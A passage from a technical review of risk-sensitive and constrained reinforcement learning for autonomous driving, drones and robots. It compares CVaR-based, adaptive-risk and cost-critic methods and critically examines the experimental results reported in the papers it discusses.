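Suppose a car can cross an intersection now, with the returns of the risky action above, or wait one step for a penalty of 0.1. If it waits, the risk-neutral policy would cross at the next step with the same danger. The average of the worst fifth of returns is −15 for crossing now and −15.1 for waiting, so the car crosses. It would cross even if staying put for good carried a total penalty of only 2, because the critic never learned the value of staying put.

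This two-step method still worked fairly well in *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll, 2019). The researchers trained a quantile agent for a T-junction where the other drivers were either all passive or all aggressive, with equal probability, and the agent didn't know which. While driving, it chose the action with the best average over the worst 70 per cent of returns, a mild level of caution that the researchers had picked using the training scenarios.

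Over four crossing scenarios with 10,000 test runs each, this reduced the collision rate from 1.68 to 0.70 per cent. In three of them, crossing took only about 0.1 seconds longer. In the fourth, which involved a platoon of vehicles, the collision rate fell from 1.15 per cent to zero, but the average crossing time rose from 7.0 to 10.8 seconds. With the Wang measure, which shifts weight towards low quantiles, the car never crossed within the 14-second limit.

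Waiting may have looked good at every step because the critic's value estimates were based on the car crossing later, while the cautious rule kept postponing the crossing. Each step carried a penalty of 5, so with a discount factor of 0.95 even waiting for ever added up to a penalty of only 100, a tenth of the penalty for a collision. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that decisions may be inconsistent over time, but value the ability to change the risk measure while driving.

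CVaR also helped when every other driver was aggressive, lowering the collision rate from 2.10 to 1.18 per cent. There was no uncertainty about driver type in that test, so some of the benefit probably came from making up for errors in the critic.

### A robot that accepts different levels

In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) gave the risk level to both the actor and the critic of a wheeled robot. The critic learned quantiles of the return instead of assuming a normal distribution. As in the driving agent, each episode used one randomly drawn risk level. For the updates, they compared reusing that level with drawing a new one for every stored experience. Drawing new levels lets experience from a bold episode also train cautious behaviour, and it led to fewer collisions.

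The table gives results for this version in 500 simulated episodes. The robot either saw only the area ahead or had sparse range readings all around it. SAC is an ordinary risk-neutral actor-critic. The power setting is more cautious than judging an action by the worst of two draws from its returns, but less cautious than judging it by the worst of three.

| Agent | View ahead, collisions per episode | View ahead, reward | Sparse view, collisions per episode | Sparse view, reward |
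|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst quarter | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| CVaR, all returns (neutral) | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| Power, parameter −1.5 | 0.48 | 512 | 0.17 | 479 |
| SAC | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |
| Collision penalty doubled | 1.58 | 488 | 0.81 | 506 |

The neutral setting had far fewer collisions than SAC, so the new critic and network account for part of the improvement. Lowering the risk level reduced collisions further, although with the view ahead, the worst-quarter setting had no fewer collisions than the worst-half setting and earned less reward. Doubling the collision penalty helped less, when tested in an agent that took the penalty's size as an input. Choi and colleagues report how much results varied between episodes, but not between training runs.

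They also tested the agents on a physical robot in an office, with one run in each direction along a 54-metre course. SAC had five collisions in its two runs. The adjustable agent had two in eight runs, both at its less cautious settings, while agents trained separately for each setting had none in eight. At the worst-quarter setting, the adjustable agent took 107 and 114 seconds, and the separately trained one took 141 and 128. Two runs per setting are too few to rank the agents, but they show that the policies could work outside the simulator.

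### Caution in unfamiliar states

Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent set its own level at every step. Their method, ARA, measures how unfamiliar a state is by random network distillation. One network with fixed random weights turns the state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions are good for states like those it has often seen and poor for new ones. If u is the prediction error divided by its running average, then

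level = exp(−u)

A perfectly predicted state gets a level of 1, which is risk-neutral. An average error gives 0.37, and three times the average gives 0.05.

Schubert and colleagues reason that an agent learns to avoid falls because they are penalised, so states near a fall stay rare and unfamiliar. But the signal detects lack of experience, so it indicates danger only where dangerous states are also unfamiliar. It could flag a harmless new surface and miss a danger that the agent has met many times.

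Lowering the level helps only if the critic already predicts some bad outcomes, perhaps because it has learned about them in similar states.

### What the factor of 7 compares

The abstract of the ARA paper reports failure rates reduced by up to a factor of 7. That figure comes from BipedalWalkerHardcore, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot walks on rough ground and a failure is a fall. The factor is 7 relative to agents with a fixed level of risk aversion and 4 relative to the ordinary risk-neutral agent. The fixed risk-averse agents therefore fell more often than the risk-neutral one, which makes them a weak baseline for safety.

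ARA's fewer falls didn't give it a higher average return than the fixed risk levels of 0.5 and 0.75, which both did better, although all the agents were fairly close. Each fall subtracts 100 from the return, so an agent that falls much less often and still has a similar return must be getting less reward from walking. ARA probably avoided some falls by covering less ground.

Schubert and colleagues tested only three fixed levels, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and chose 0.25 because it is common in other work. On a simulated four-legged robot whose mass and friction changed between episodes, ARA's final return was at least 14 per cent higher than that of every alternative. On a one-legged hopper, ARA only matched the fixed level of 0.75. The best fixed levels for the two robots were at opposite ends of the tested range. This is a good argument for adapting the level to the robot, but not necessarily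 for changing it at every step.

Their direct evidence against fixed levels comes from a small grid in which wind can turn the agent towards lava. They tried levels in steps of 0.1, with 100 episodes at each. With a north wind, the failure rate ranged from 22 to 33 per cent and the best level was 0.1. With an east wind, it ranged from 34 to 49 per cent and the best level was 0.9. Chance alone could produce these differences, because even if the level made no difference, ten independent sets of 100 episodes would typically show a gap of 14 or 15 percentage points between the best and the worst. Chance would also explain why the best levels followed no obvious pattern.

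ARA's caution can also sustain itself, because an agent that avoids unfamiliar states doesn't gain the experience that would make them familiar. When the four-legged robot's mass and friction stayed constant, the ARA runs that stayed more cautious did worse, while in a successful run the agent became bolder around the time it learned to walk. On an easier two-legged robot, ARA earned about 23 per cent more reward than an agent with a fixed risk level of 0.25, but the risk-neutral agent earned more than either.

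The formula used to set the risk level also mattered. On the four-legged robot, the linear formula 1 − u did much worse than exp(−u). Schubert and colleagues credit the exponential's strong reaction to small errors, but a more likely reason is that it allows more risk, since exp(−u) is greater than 1 − u whenever u is not zero.

### A drone that reacts to the spread of returns

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, used a different signal for a drone weighing 27.5 grams. Four lasers detected obstacles in four directions, so much of the surroundings stayed hidden. The method, ART-IQN, uses an implicit quantile network trained with a random level in each episode. In flight, it measures the spread of the worse half of the returns:

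V = average of (quantile − median)² over the lower half of the quantiles

This is nearly the mirror image of the DLTV bonus, which encourages exploration based on the spread of the better half of the return distribution. The level falls as V rises.

Liu and colleagues describe the adjustment as a forecast, in which each change in V updates two weights. But successive changes simply add up to the difference between the current V and its starting value V₀. With their settings, the rule therefore reduces to

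level = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(V − V₀ − c))

where c depends on the starting weights. The level follows the current spread and keeps no memory of how the spread got there. It also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying them by ten multiplies V by a hundred.

Spread is a better measure of danger than unfamiliarity is, but it can fall as danger rises. For the risky action with its one-in-ten chance of −40, V is 500. If the chance of −40 rises to 60 per cent, the median and the whole lower half are −40, so V is 0 and the rule selects its boldest level. The average return is then so low that even a risk-neutral agent may avoid the action, but V has still failed as a measure of danger.

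The table shows simulated flights through 100 random environments at each obstacle count. Most flights that neither succeeded nor crashed ran out of time.

| Level | 6 obstacles: success | Collision | Time | 12 obstacles: success | Collision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 15% | 12.5 s | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| 0.25 | 72% | 17% | 10.2 s | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| 0.5 | 73% | 19% | 8.5 s | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
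| 0.75 | 69% | 22% | 8.6 s | 62% | 31% | 8.6 s |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 7.9 s | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| Adaptive | 77% | 17% | 8.3 s | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

The adaptive drone had the highest success rate in both rows of tests, but its lead over the best fixed level was only three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance in 100 flights. Its advantage is clearer when safety and speed are considered together. With 12 obstacles, it crashed about as rarely as the drone fixed at 0.1 and took 36 per cent less time. With only two obstacles, it did no better than the fixed levels.

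In 15 real flights per agent, the adaptive drone and the cautious drone, fixed at a risk level of 0.1, reached the goal every time, while the risk-neutral drone crashed five times. The adaptive drone was 15 to 20 per cent faster than the cautious one. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of the field, credits ART-IQN with higher success rates than fixed policies, but in these flights its only advantage over the cautious drone was speed. Liu and colleagues didn't test any risk level between 0.1 and 1 in real flights, and in simulation with six obstacles a drone fixed at 0.5 was almost as fast as the adaptive one. A laptop ran the policy and an external camera system supplied the drone's position. All the drones got stuck in a U-shaped obstacle.

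### Whether changing the level is worth it

Changing the risk level has a sound theoretical basis. As an earlier section explained, an agent that maximises the CVaR of its whole return has to take into account the reward it has already collected, so it may be right to become bolder or more cautious along the way. ARA and ART-IQN respond to unfamiliarity and spread rather than to past reward, so the evidence that they help has to come from experiments.

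Those experiments compare a continuously varying risk level with only three or five fixed ones. A finer search for the best fixed level, on environments separate from the final tests, would make the comparison fairer to the fixed level. Another useful test would be to replay the adaptive agent's levels in random order, which would keep the same mix of levels but make them unrelated to the situation. If the agent did as well as before, the signal would be contributing nothing. Neither team reports such a test.

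Both methods also assume that caution is the safe response to uncertainty. In a busy merge, a high spread of returns would push ART-IQN towards a low level, and at a low level the 2019 driving agent stopped merging. On a real road, a car that hesitates in a merging lane can cause a crash. An agent set to a low level accounts for such crashes only if the simulator includes them and the reward penalises them. In the CARLA experiment described earlier, choosing actions by a low quantile more than doubled the rate of collisions with cars.

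Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, choose the level of risk by results instead. They train several policies for a four-legged robot, each of which maximises average return while keeping the CVaR of a different worst fraction of returns above a threshold. These policies still learn from their best episodes, unlike agents trained only on the worst returns. In a new environment, an optimistic bandit algorithm tries one policy per episode and increasingly uses the one with the highest return, so it will use a cautious policy less if hesitating lowers that policy's return.

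Zeng and Dixit report nearly twice the average and worst-case performance of ordinary PPO under unfamiliar conditions, and say that the bandit finds the best policy within two minutes. The performance gain comes from training with the constraint, not from switching between risk levels. In an unchanging environment, the bandit can do no better than the best of its fixed policies. It also has to try the bold policies on the actual robot to learn that they cause falls, which would be unacceptable for a car.

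In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) criticise methods such as ART-IQN for fixing the risk level throughout each training episode but changing it at every step in flight, so the agent has never practised with a changing level. Their agent trains with new random quantile weights at each decision, using essentially the same formula as PQR. When deployed, it judges each action by the least favourable weights in a permitted set. They report fewer collisions and more successful runs on several simulated vehicles.

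Judging actions by the least favourable weights in a permitted set removes the need for a danger signal, but the designer must still decide how cautious the agent should be. For example, the CVaR of the worst tenth of outcomes is the lowest average return an action can have when no outcome may get more than ten times its ordinary weight. If the permitted set stays the same throughout a run, this method is another fixed risk measure, and the size of the set determines how cautious the agent is, just as the level does in CVaR.

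## Estimating collision risk separately from reward in simulated driving

Most of the driving agents described so far learned about crashes only through the return, which combines rewards for progress with penalties for collisions. Suppose a trip scores 150 if a car crosses an intersection at once, 130 if it waits for a larger gap, and −90 if it crashes. A car that always crosses at once and crashes one time in twelve has an average return of 130, the same as a car that always waits and never crashes, so the dangerous car can't be told apart from the safe one by average return.

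A return distribution would show the difference in this case, but in general a low return may also come from a long delay or a wrong turn. An agent can instead learn a separate estimate of collision risk for each action, which engineers can then compare with actual crashes.

### Excluding a dangerous action or penalising it

For this, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) gives the standard form of the resulting problem, known as a constrained Markov decision process:

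maximise the average return, while keeping the average total cost at or below a limit

If a collision ends the trip and the agent doesn't discount later costs, the average total cost is the probability of a collision.

Suppose the car at the intersection has these estimates:

| Action | Collision probability | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 2% | 145.2 |
| Wait | 0.1% | 129.8 |

A car following a maximum-reward policy crosses at once. If the car excludes every action with a collision probability above 1 per cent, it waits, which lowers its average return by 15.4 and prevents 19 crashes per thousand trips.

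The car could instead keep both actions and score each one by

average return − lambda × collision probability

With lambda at 100, crossing scores 143.2 and waiting 129.7, so the car still crosses. It waits only if lambda is above about 812. A penalty of this kind never rules an action out, because a high enough return can outweigh it.

Now suppose the true collision probability for crossing is 2 per cent but the critic estimates 0.8 per cent. The estimate is below the 1 per cent limit, so the car crosses for the higher return. Over 10,000 trips, it crashes about 200 times instead of 10. Such an error can easily happen, because after 100 crossings there is a 40 per cent chance that the car has crashed at most once, which would put its observed crash rate within the limit. If the critic instead put crossing over the limit but overestimated the risk of waiting at 1.2 per cent, the car would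 have no permitted action.

Underestimates do more harm when there are more actions to choose from. Suppose a car has eight actions, each with a true collision probability of 2 per cent, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5 per cent. If the errors are independent, at least one action gets the low estimate and falls within the limit 255 times in 256. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) identifies underestimated cost as a major problem for agents that learn from stored experience. Its method raises the estimate by dropping the critics' lowest cost quantiles before averaging the rest.

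Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, exclude actions during training as well as afterwards. Their critic's target is

reward + gamma × highest next value among the permitted actions

They use a small example to show why adding a filter only after training can give a poor result. One turn leads to a choice between an unsafe route with a reward of 3 and a safe route with a reward of 1. Another turn leads to a safe route with a reward of 2. An agent trained without the filter takes the first turn to get the reward of 3. The filter then blocks the unsafe route, so the agent gets 1 instead of 2.

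In simulated highway driving, agents with a constraint filter added only after training never changed lanes. Agents trained with the constraints drove closer to their desired speed and broke none of the rules. But a fixed rule, not a learned estimate, determined which lane changes were unsafe, and every agent followed it while driving. The comparison therefore concerns keeping to the right and limiting lane changes, and doesn't show that training with the constraints prevents more crashes.

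### Separate critics with a learned weight

Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, take the penalty approach. Their method, SafeDQN, has one critic for return and one for risk, with these training targets:

- reward + gamma × highest next return, for the return critic
- cost + gamma × lowest next risk, for the risk critic

The agent chooses the action with the highest return minus lambda times risk. (The paper's formula adds the risk term, but the method makes sense only if the agent subtracts it.)

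The return critic's target is calculated as if the car will maximise return after this action, and the risk critic's target as if it will drive as safely as possible. The car does neither, so its true risk can be higher than the estimate. For example, an action might be safe only if the car brakes hard at the next step, but the combined score might then favour driving on. Schmidt and colleagues also tested a version that uses the combined score to choose the next action in both targets.

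Their formal problem requires the risk of every action to stay below a limit, but the algorithm doesn't exclude actions that exceed it. The limit only adjusts lambda, once every 2,000 steps:

new lambda = old lambda + recent crashes per episode − 0.001

Lambda starts at 100, and training lasts 2 million steps, or about 1,000 updates. If the car never crashed, lambda would fall by only 1 in total. If it crashed in a fifth of episodes throughout, lambda would rise by about 200. With these settings, the agent can become more cautious but hardly less so, and the starting value has a lasting effect. Schmidt and colleagues present the learned weight as a way to avoid manual tuning, but someone still has to choose that starting value.

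The reward and cost also don't fully separate progress from danger, because a collision subtracts 100 from the reward as well as adding 1 to the cost. The researchers included this penalty so that methods without a cost signal could learn to avoid crashes too.

The risk estimate also affects exploration. SafeDQN acts at random for 50,000 steps, then lowers its share of random actions to 5 per cent over the next 200,000. It chooses its other actions by the combined score, so it collects less data on those it considers dangerous. If it overestimates an action's risk, it may discover this only through random picks. At the 5 per cent rate, with eight actions to choose from, it picks any particular one at random about once in 160 steps.

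Li and colleagues limit exploration by cost instead. Their agent shifts its actions towards those that might have a higher return, but only as far as

remaining cost allowance / rate at which the shift increases the estimated cost

If the limit is 10, the estimated cost is 8 and each unit of shift adds 4, the agent can shift its action by at most half a unit. If the estimated cost is already above the limit, the agent doesn't shift its actions in any direction that raises the cost. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this method depends on accurate cost estimates and so can't reliably control danger early in training.

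### Returns and crash rates in six scenarios

Schmidt and colleagues tested SafeDQN in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The car followed a fixed route and chose lane changes and target speeds. It earned up to 1 per step for speed and 100 for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for a crash or a wrong turn. The table gives average returns over four training runs, with crash rates in brackets. RCPO+ is an actor-critic method. Like SafeDQN, it has separate critics for return and cost and a learned penalty weight.

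| Scenario | DQN | PPO | RCPO+ | SafeDQN | SafeDQN, alternative targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 78 (0%) | 141 (8%) | 149 (4%) | 150 (0%) | 158 (0%) |
| Right turn | 74 (30%) | 111 (10%) | 71 (4%) | 156 (0%) | 151 (0%) |
| Roundabout | 42 (4%) | 118 (18%) | 66 (6%) | 44 (0%) | 97 (0%) |
| Highway drive | 14 (20%) | 144 (20%) | 153 (16%) | 107 (18%) | 96 (38%) |
| Highway merge | 4 (0%) | 45 (2%) | 21 (0%) | 5 (0%) | 4 (0%) |
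| Highway split | 40 (0%) | 148 (6%) | 66 (0%) | 132 (0%) | 88 (1%) |

Schmidt and colleagues write that SafeDQN was much safer than all three baselines in five of the six scenarios. In their table, it had a lower crash rate than all of them only in the right turn and the roundabout. In the left turn, the merge and the split, SafeDQN and at least one baseline had no crashes, although SafeDQN had a much higher return than the crash-free baselines in the left turn and the split.

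SafeDQN did poorly in the other two highway scenarios. In the merge, its return of 5 means that it rarely reached the goal or often took a wrong turn, and RCPO+ earned more without crashing. On the highway drive, RCPO+ had a higher return and fewer crashes. The researchers suggest that their set of actions is poorly suited to highway driving when the policy isn't random. In the roundabout, SafeDQN didn't crash but earned less than half of PPO's return.

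The crash rates also depend on which policies the researchers chose to report. They tested each agent for 100 episodes at regular intervals during training. From each run, they kept the tests with crash rates in the lowest tenth and reported the one with the highest return. The paper gives the interval as 50 million steps, which is longer than training itself. If they meant 50,000, each run had 40 tests.

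Choosing a safe policy this way is sensible, but reporting the result of the same test makes the policy look safer than it is. Suppose a car crashes in 3 per cent of episodes throughout training. At least four of 40 tests will usually have no more than one crash, so the reported rate would be 0 or 1 per cent. The researchers applied the rule to every method, which makes the comparison fairer, but the selected policies needed another test on new episodes.

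Using separate critics allowed Schmidt and colleagues to check the risk estimates directly. They counted an action as high-risk if its estimate exceeded a threshold, then checked whether a crash followed immediately. In the three city scenarios, the risk critic flagged 93 to 96 per cent of the actions that led to a crash, and 97 to 98 per cent of its flags were correct. In the highway split, it missed 19 per cent of crashes. On the highway drive, only 21 per cent of its flags were followed immediately by a crash.

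This check used stored training experience, so it doesn't show how well the critic works in unfamiliar traffic. It also measured only the last step before a crash, when it may be too late to brake. A more useful test would measure how many crashes the critic predicts while the car can still avoid them.

### Putting danger into the reward

A designer can also keep a single return and penalise dangerous situations before any crash happens. Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for intersections where an obstacle hides part of the traffic. The car can stop, creep at 1 metre per second or drive at 5. Its reward at each step is

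0.8 × risk reward + 0.2 × speed / top speed

The risk reward ranges from −1 to 0 and depends only on the most dangerous vehicle. It is 0 if, for every other vehicle, the car can either stop before their paths cross or leave the crossing area at least 3 seconds before the other vehicle could arrive. Below 3 seconds, the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall and reaches its maximum at 0.1 seconds.

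The weights determine how much danger the car accepts. If it can no longer stop in time, driving at top speed with a gap of t seconds earns

0.2 − 0.8 × ((3 − t)/2.9)²

This is positive for gaps longer than 1.55 seconds. A designer who considers 1.55 seconds too short would have to change the weights or the desired gap.

Kamran and colleagues compared this reward with one based only on outcomes, which gave 1 for a successful crossing and −2 for a collision. In CARLA, agents trained with the outcome reward tended to drive fast and then stop suddenly, while those trained with the risk reward slowed down earlier. The risk reward also led to more successful crossings in dense traffic, and with severe occlusion, noisy sensors or a shorter sensor range. But the outcome reward was a weak baseline. If we ignore discounting and a tiny time penalty, crossing has a higher expected reward than waiting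 for ever whenever the chance of a collision is below one third. A larger collision penalty might have reduced the difference between the two rewards' results.

The researchers also tested a rule-based car that moved only when it could rule out a collision in the worst case. With a sensor range of 40 metres, it never found a safe enough moment to cross. The trained car did cross, because its reward allowed it to trade some risk for progress.

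In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) use a more detailed risk term. Like Knox and colleagues, they warn that a car may crash into an obstacle if waiting behind it is penalised more than crashing, so their reward doesn't penalise running out of time. At each step, the reward penalises the car for being too close to other vehicles and obstacles.

The required distance has a fixed part and a part that depends on speed. When the agent follows another car, the speed-dependent part assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as possible while the agent accelerates during its reaction time and then brakes gently. With the paper's settings and both cars at 4 metres per second, this part is about 4.7 metres. For vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty depends on the time until they would collide if both accelerated.

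The table compares the full reward with the same reward without the risk term, on intersections in CARLA that the agents hadn't seen in training. A density of 1 is the maximum amount of traffic and obstacles.

| Result | Density 0.5: without / with | Density 0.75: without / with | Density 1: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 35.5% / 19.6% | 53.9% / 30.5% | 62.7% / 38.8% |
| Off-road incidents | 0.2% / 7.3% | 0.1% / 8.9% | 0.0% / 12.8% |
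| Successful trips | 64.0% / 73.1% | 45.5% / 60.6% | 36.3% / 48.4% |

Collision rates fell by an average of 21 percentage points, and by between 38 and 45 per cent of the original rate at each traffic density. The abstract reports the average fall as 21 per cent instead of 21 percentage points. Cars also succeeded more often, and they were no slower except for a small drop in speed in denser traffic.

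However, off-road incidents rose. The increase was about half as large as the fall in collisions in the densest traffic, and 38 per cent as large at a density of 0.75. A likely reason is that the risk term penalises closeness to vehicles and obstacles but not to the edge of the road, so the car swerves off the road to avoid them. Abouelazm and colleagues call the increase in dense traffic slight and part of a necessary trade-off. Whether it is acceptable depends on what lies beside the road, which their reward doesn't take into account.

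When the reward includes a risk term, the trained critic again provides only one number per action. An engineer can calculate the risk term for the current situation but can't read the predicted chance of a crash from the critic. Separate critics for return and risk provide that prediction, although either estimate can be wrong. An agent can combine the two approaches by learning from early warnings in the reward and estimating collision risk separately.

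### How a limit on average cost permits severe crashes

Schmidt and colleagues set their limit at one crash per thousand episodes. A car could meet this limit by never crashing in 99 per cent of situations and crashing one time in ten in the other 1 per cent. If that 1 per cent all involved children crossing the road, few designers would accept the danger, even though the average crash rate was within the limit.

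Every collision also has the same cost in this set-up, regardless of severity. Giving more severe collisions higher costs would only partly solve this. If a scrape costs 1 and a severe crash costs 100, a limit of 0.1 on the average cost per trip allows a scrape every ten trips or a severe crash every thousand. Limiting the CVaR of costs would distinguish them, because the worst hundredth of trips has an average cost of 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

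*Brain-SAD* (2026) distinguishes limits on cumulative cost from limits on each individual action. Limits on each action can prevent a car from offsetting one very dangerous decision with many safe ones, but small risks still add up. If each decision has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an immediate crash, a trip with 200 decisions has an 18 per cent chance of ending in a crash.

Checking a strict limit also takes many trips. A car would need about 3,000 trips without a crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its crash rate is below one in a thousand. A test of 100 trips without a crash shows only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. Training also becomes harder as the car drives more safely, because its risk critic has fewer crashes to learn from.

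### Simulated and recorded traffic

Other cars in a simulator may make bad driving look safe by getting out of the way. Schmidt and colleagues found that random driving did fairly well in their highway simulation, partly because the traffic adapted to the car's lane changes. They made the traffic less predictable by having nearby cars brake or change speed at random, and early tests suggested that training with these disturbances improved safety. Real drivers can make mistakes that such simple disturbances don't include.

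Kalweit and colleagues trained an agent on human driving data from 147 hours of recordings of German highways, from which they extracted about 5,000 lane changes. In simulated tests with 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, it drove as well as an agent trained in simulation, but it did worse in denser traffic.

In *CIMRL*, Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024) tested a method from the self-driving company Nuro on recorded traffic. A model trained to imitate human drivers proposes several paths, and a risk critic excludes those whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. If any paths remain, one policy chooses among them to make progress. If none remain, a recovery policy chooses to keep risk low. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead adds random noise to an action when a learned model predicts that it has a high collision risk. The noise could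 make the action safer or more dangerous.

On recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, CIMRL collided in 16.8 per cent of cases and drove off the road in 21.7 per cent, compared with 18.0 and 24.7 per cent for the actor-critic SAC. The imitation model alone collided in more than 41 per cent of cases but left the road less often, in about 14 to 15 per cent. Most of the reduction in collisions compared with imitation may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general, not from the risk critic. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) had already reduced failures in the hardest scenarios by over 38 per cent by adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards to imitation.

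These collision rates are weak evidence of how often the car would crash on real roads, because the recorded cars don't react to it. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive straight into it. Booher and colleagues point out that even a car that drives perfectly after a small deviation may therefore crash. On 30,000 of the company's own scenes, chosen to be difficult, CIMRL had collisions in 82 per cent. When they added paths from a rule-based planner, the car got stuck in 17 per cent of scenes instead of 55, but the collision rate rose to 88 per cent.

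Results on recorded traffic also depend heavily on the location. *DRIVE* (2025) compared four methods on two sets of recordings from the inD traffic dataset. Collision rates ranged from 0 to 1.4 per cent on one set and from 3.3 to 3.8 per cent on the other, so they varied more between the sets than between the methods.

Booher and colleagues write that their simulated results gave them the confidence to run CIMRL on public roads. They don't report how far the cars drove there, how often a human had to intervene or whether there were any collisions.

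## Limiting a vehicle's speed until it has learned what is safe

A car that learns by driving on real ground doesn't depend on a simulator's traffic or on recordings that can't react to it, but its crashes can damage it or require someone to put it back on its wheels. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a small off-road car this way. The fastest safe driving is only slightly slower than driving that rolls the car over, so the car has to approach the speed at which it rolls without reaching it too often.

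RACER combines several distributional critics, an actor, and a speed limit that changes during training. The critics assign probabilities to a fixed set of possible returns instead of learning quantiles. The actor chooses steering and speed to maximise CVaR, the average of the worst returns (for example, the worst tenth). The actor doesn't track the reward the car has already collected, although Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that the best policy for this objective may depend on it.

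### Pooling the critics' predictions

Each critic learns separately, so disagreement among them is a sign of ignorance, as in the earlier methods that train several predictors. RACER combines their predictions into one distribution, weighting each critic equally, and computes CVaR from it.

Suppose one critic predicts a return of 10 with certainty, and another predicts 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The pooled distribution gives −10 a probability of 0.1, and its average is 8. The worst tenth of returns averages 10 for the first critic and −10 for the second, so the average of the two CVaRs is 0. But the worst tenth of the pooled returns is all −10, so the pooled CVaR is −10.

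Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the separate ones. This follows from the earlier formula that finds CVaR by choosing the best threshold. The pooled distribution has to use one threshold for all the critics, while separate CVaRs let each critic use its own best threshold. (The proof in the paper's appendix confuses pooling two predictions with averaging two returns, but the result is correct.)

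Pooling doesn't always add caution. If the second critic assigned −10 a probability of only 0.05, the average of the CVaRs and the pooled CVaR would both be 5. When the critics make the same predictions about ordinary returns, pooling makes a difference only if at least one critic assigns a crash a higher probability than the fraction used for CVaR. A single critic that predicts a possible crash also has less effect in a larger group. With nine critics that predict 10 for certain and one that assigns −10 a probability of 0.2, the pooled CVaR is 6 and the average of the CVaRs is 8.

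In one simulated rollover that Stachowicz and Levine examined, only one critic clearly predicted the failure. The average predicted return stayed high, but the pooled CVaR fell sharply. Pooling is useful in cases like this, though a single example can't show how often the critics give such a warning.

*Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) instead trains its actor on the average of the critics' CVaRs and measures ignorance separately, by their standard deviation. In the example, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 10, but the actor's objective doesn't include the standard deviation. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* also leaves out a random part of the data when training each critic, to keep the critics different from one another. If they all learned the same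 mistake, the standard deviation would be low and wouldn't reveal it.

### Why CVaR alone can miss an unfamiliar danger

CVaR computed from a single estimate protects an agent only from dangers that the estimate includes. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests this with a simulated car that plans its route from recorded data. The direct route takes 91 steps and crosses a belt of hazardous cells, with a 13.5 per cent chance of a crash. The shortest safe detour takes 136 steps.

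A car that applied a risk-averse rule based on CVaR to its best estimate still took the direct route with 67 observations per hazardous cell. With 90 observations, it crossed the hazard in 73 per cent of runs. It avoided the hazard reliably only with 167 or more. A car that used a set of models compatible with the data never took a dangerous route, regardless of the amount of data.

The first car probably needed so much data because it could choose its route cell by cell. Each hazardous cell causes a crash 1.2 per cent of the time, so after 67 observations about 45 per cent of these cells have no recorded crash, and the car can look for a path through cells that only seem safe. After 167 observations, only about 13 per cent have no recorded crash, so such a path is much harder to find.

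RACER also makes its critics' predictions less certain for speeds above the current limit, by training them to spread out those predictions and concentrate the ones for permitted speeds. If returns can range from −10 to 10, a prediction spread evenly over that range averages 0, but its worst tenth averages −9. This steers the actor strongly away from such speeds until the car has gathered data close to them.

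This is the opposite of the optimistic exploration described earlier. Li and colleagues' agent explores optimistically within a cost limit, and they measure its ignorance by the standard deviation of each quantile across its critics.

### A speed limit that rises with confidence

A car that avoided everything unfamiliar would never learn to drive fast. RACER starts with a low speed limit and raises it during training. The actor requests a speed, and a smooth function keeps that speed within the permitted range:

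actual speed = m + h × tanh((requested speed − m)/h)

Here m is the middle of the permitted range and h is half its width. With a range from 0 to 2, a request for 1 gives a speed of 1, and a request for 4 gives a speed just below 2. If the upper limit rises to 4, the same requests give 1.08 and 3.52. Raising the limit therefore changes the car's slow driving very little, but lets it drive faster when it requests a higher speed.

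The upper limit moves in whichever direction raises the CVaR, averaged over the states the car has stored. A higher limit can increase the reward for speed, but it can also raise the predicted chance of a crash. Let G be the return without a crash, L the return lost in a crash and c the pooled probability of a crash. If c is below one tenth, then

- average return = G − cL
- CVaR of the worst tenth = G − 10cL

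Suppose L is 20 and a slightly higher limit would add 0.3 to G. An agent that maximises the average would accept up to 1.5 percentage points of extra crash probability for this gain, while one that maximises the CVaR of the worst tenth would accept only 0.15 points.

The same speed limit applies to the whole course. A speed that is safe on a straight can be too high for a bend, so the actor still has to learn to slow down. The limit can also stop rising too early if the critics remain uncertain about higher speeds, because the car then gathers no data at those speeds.

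### Rollovers and speed in simulation

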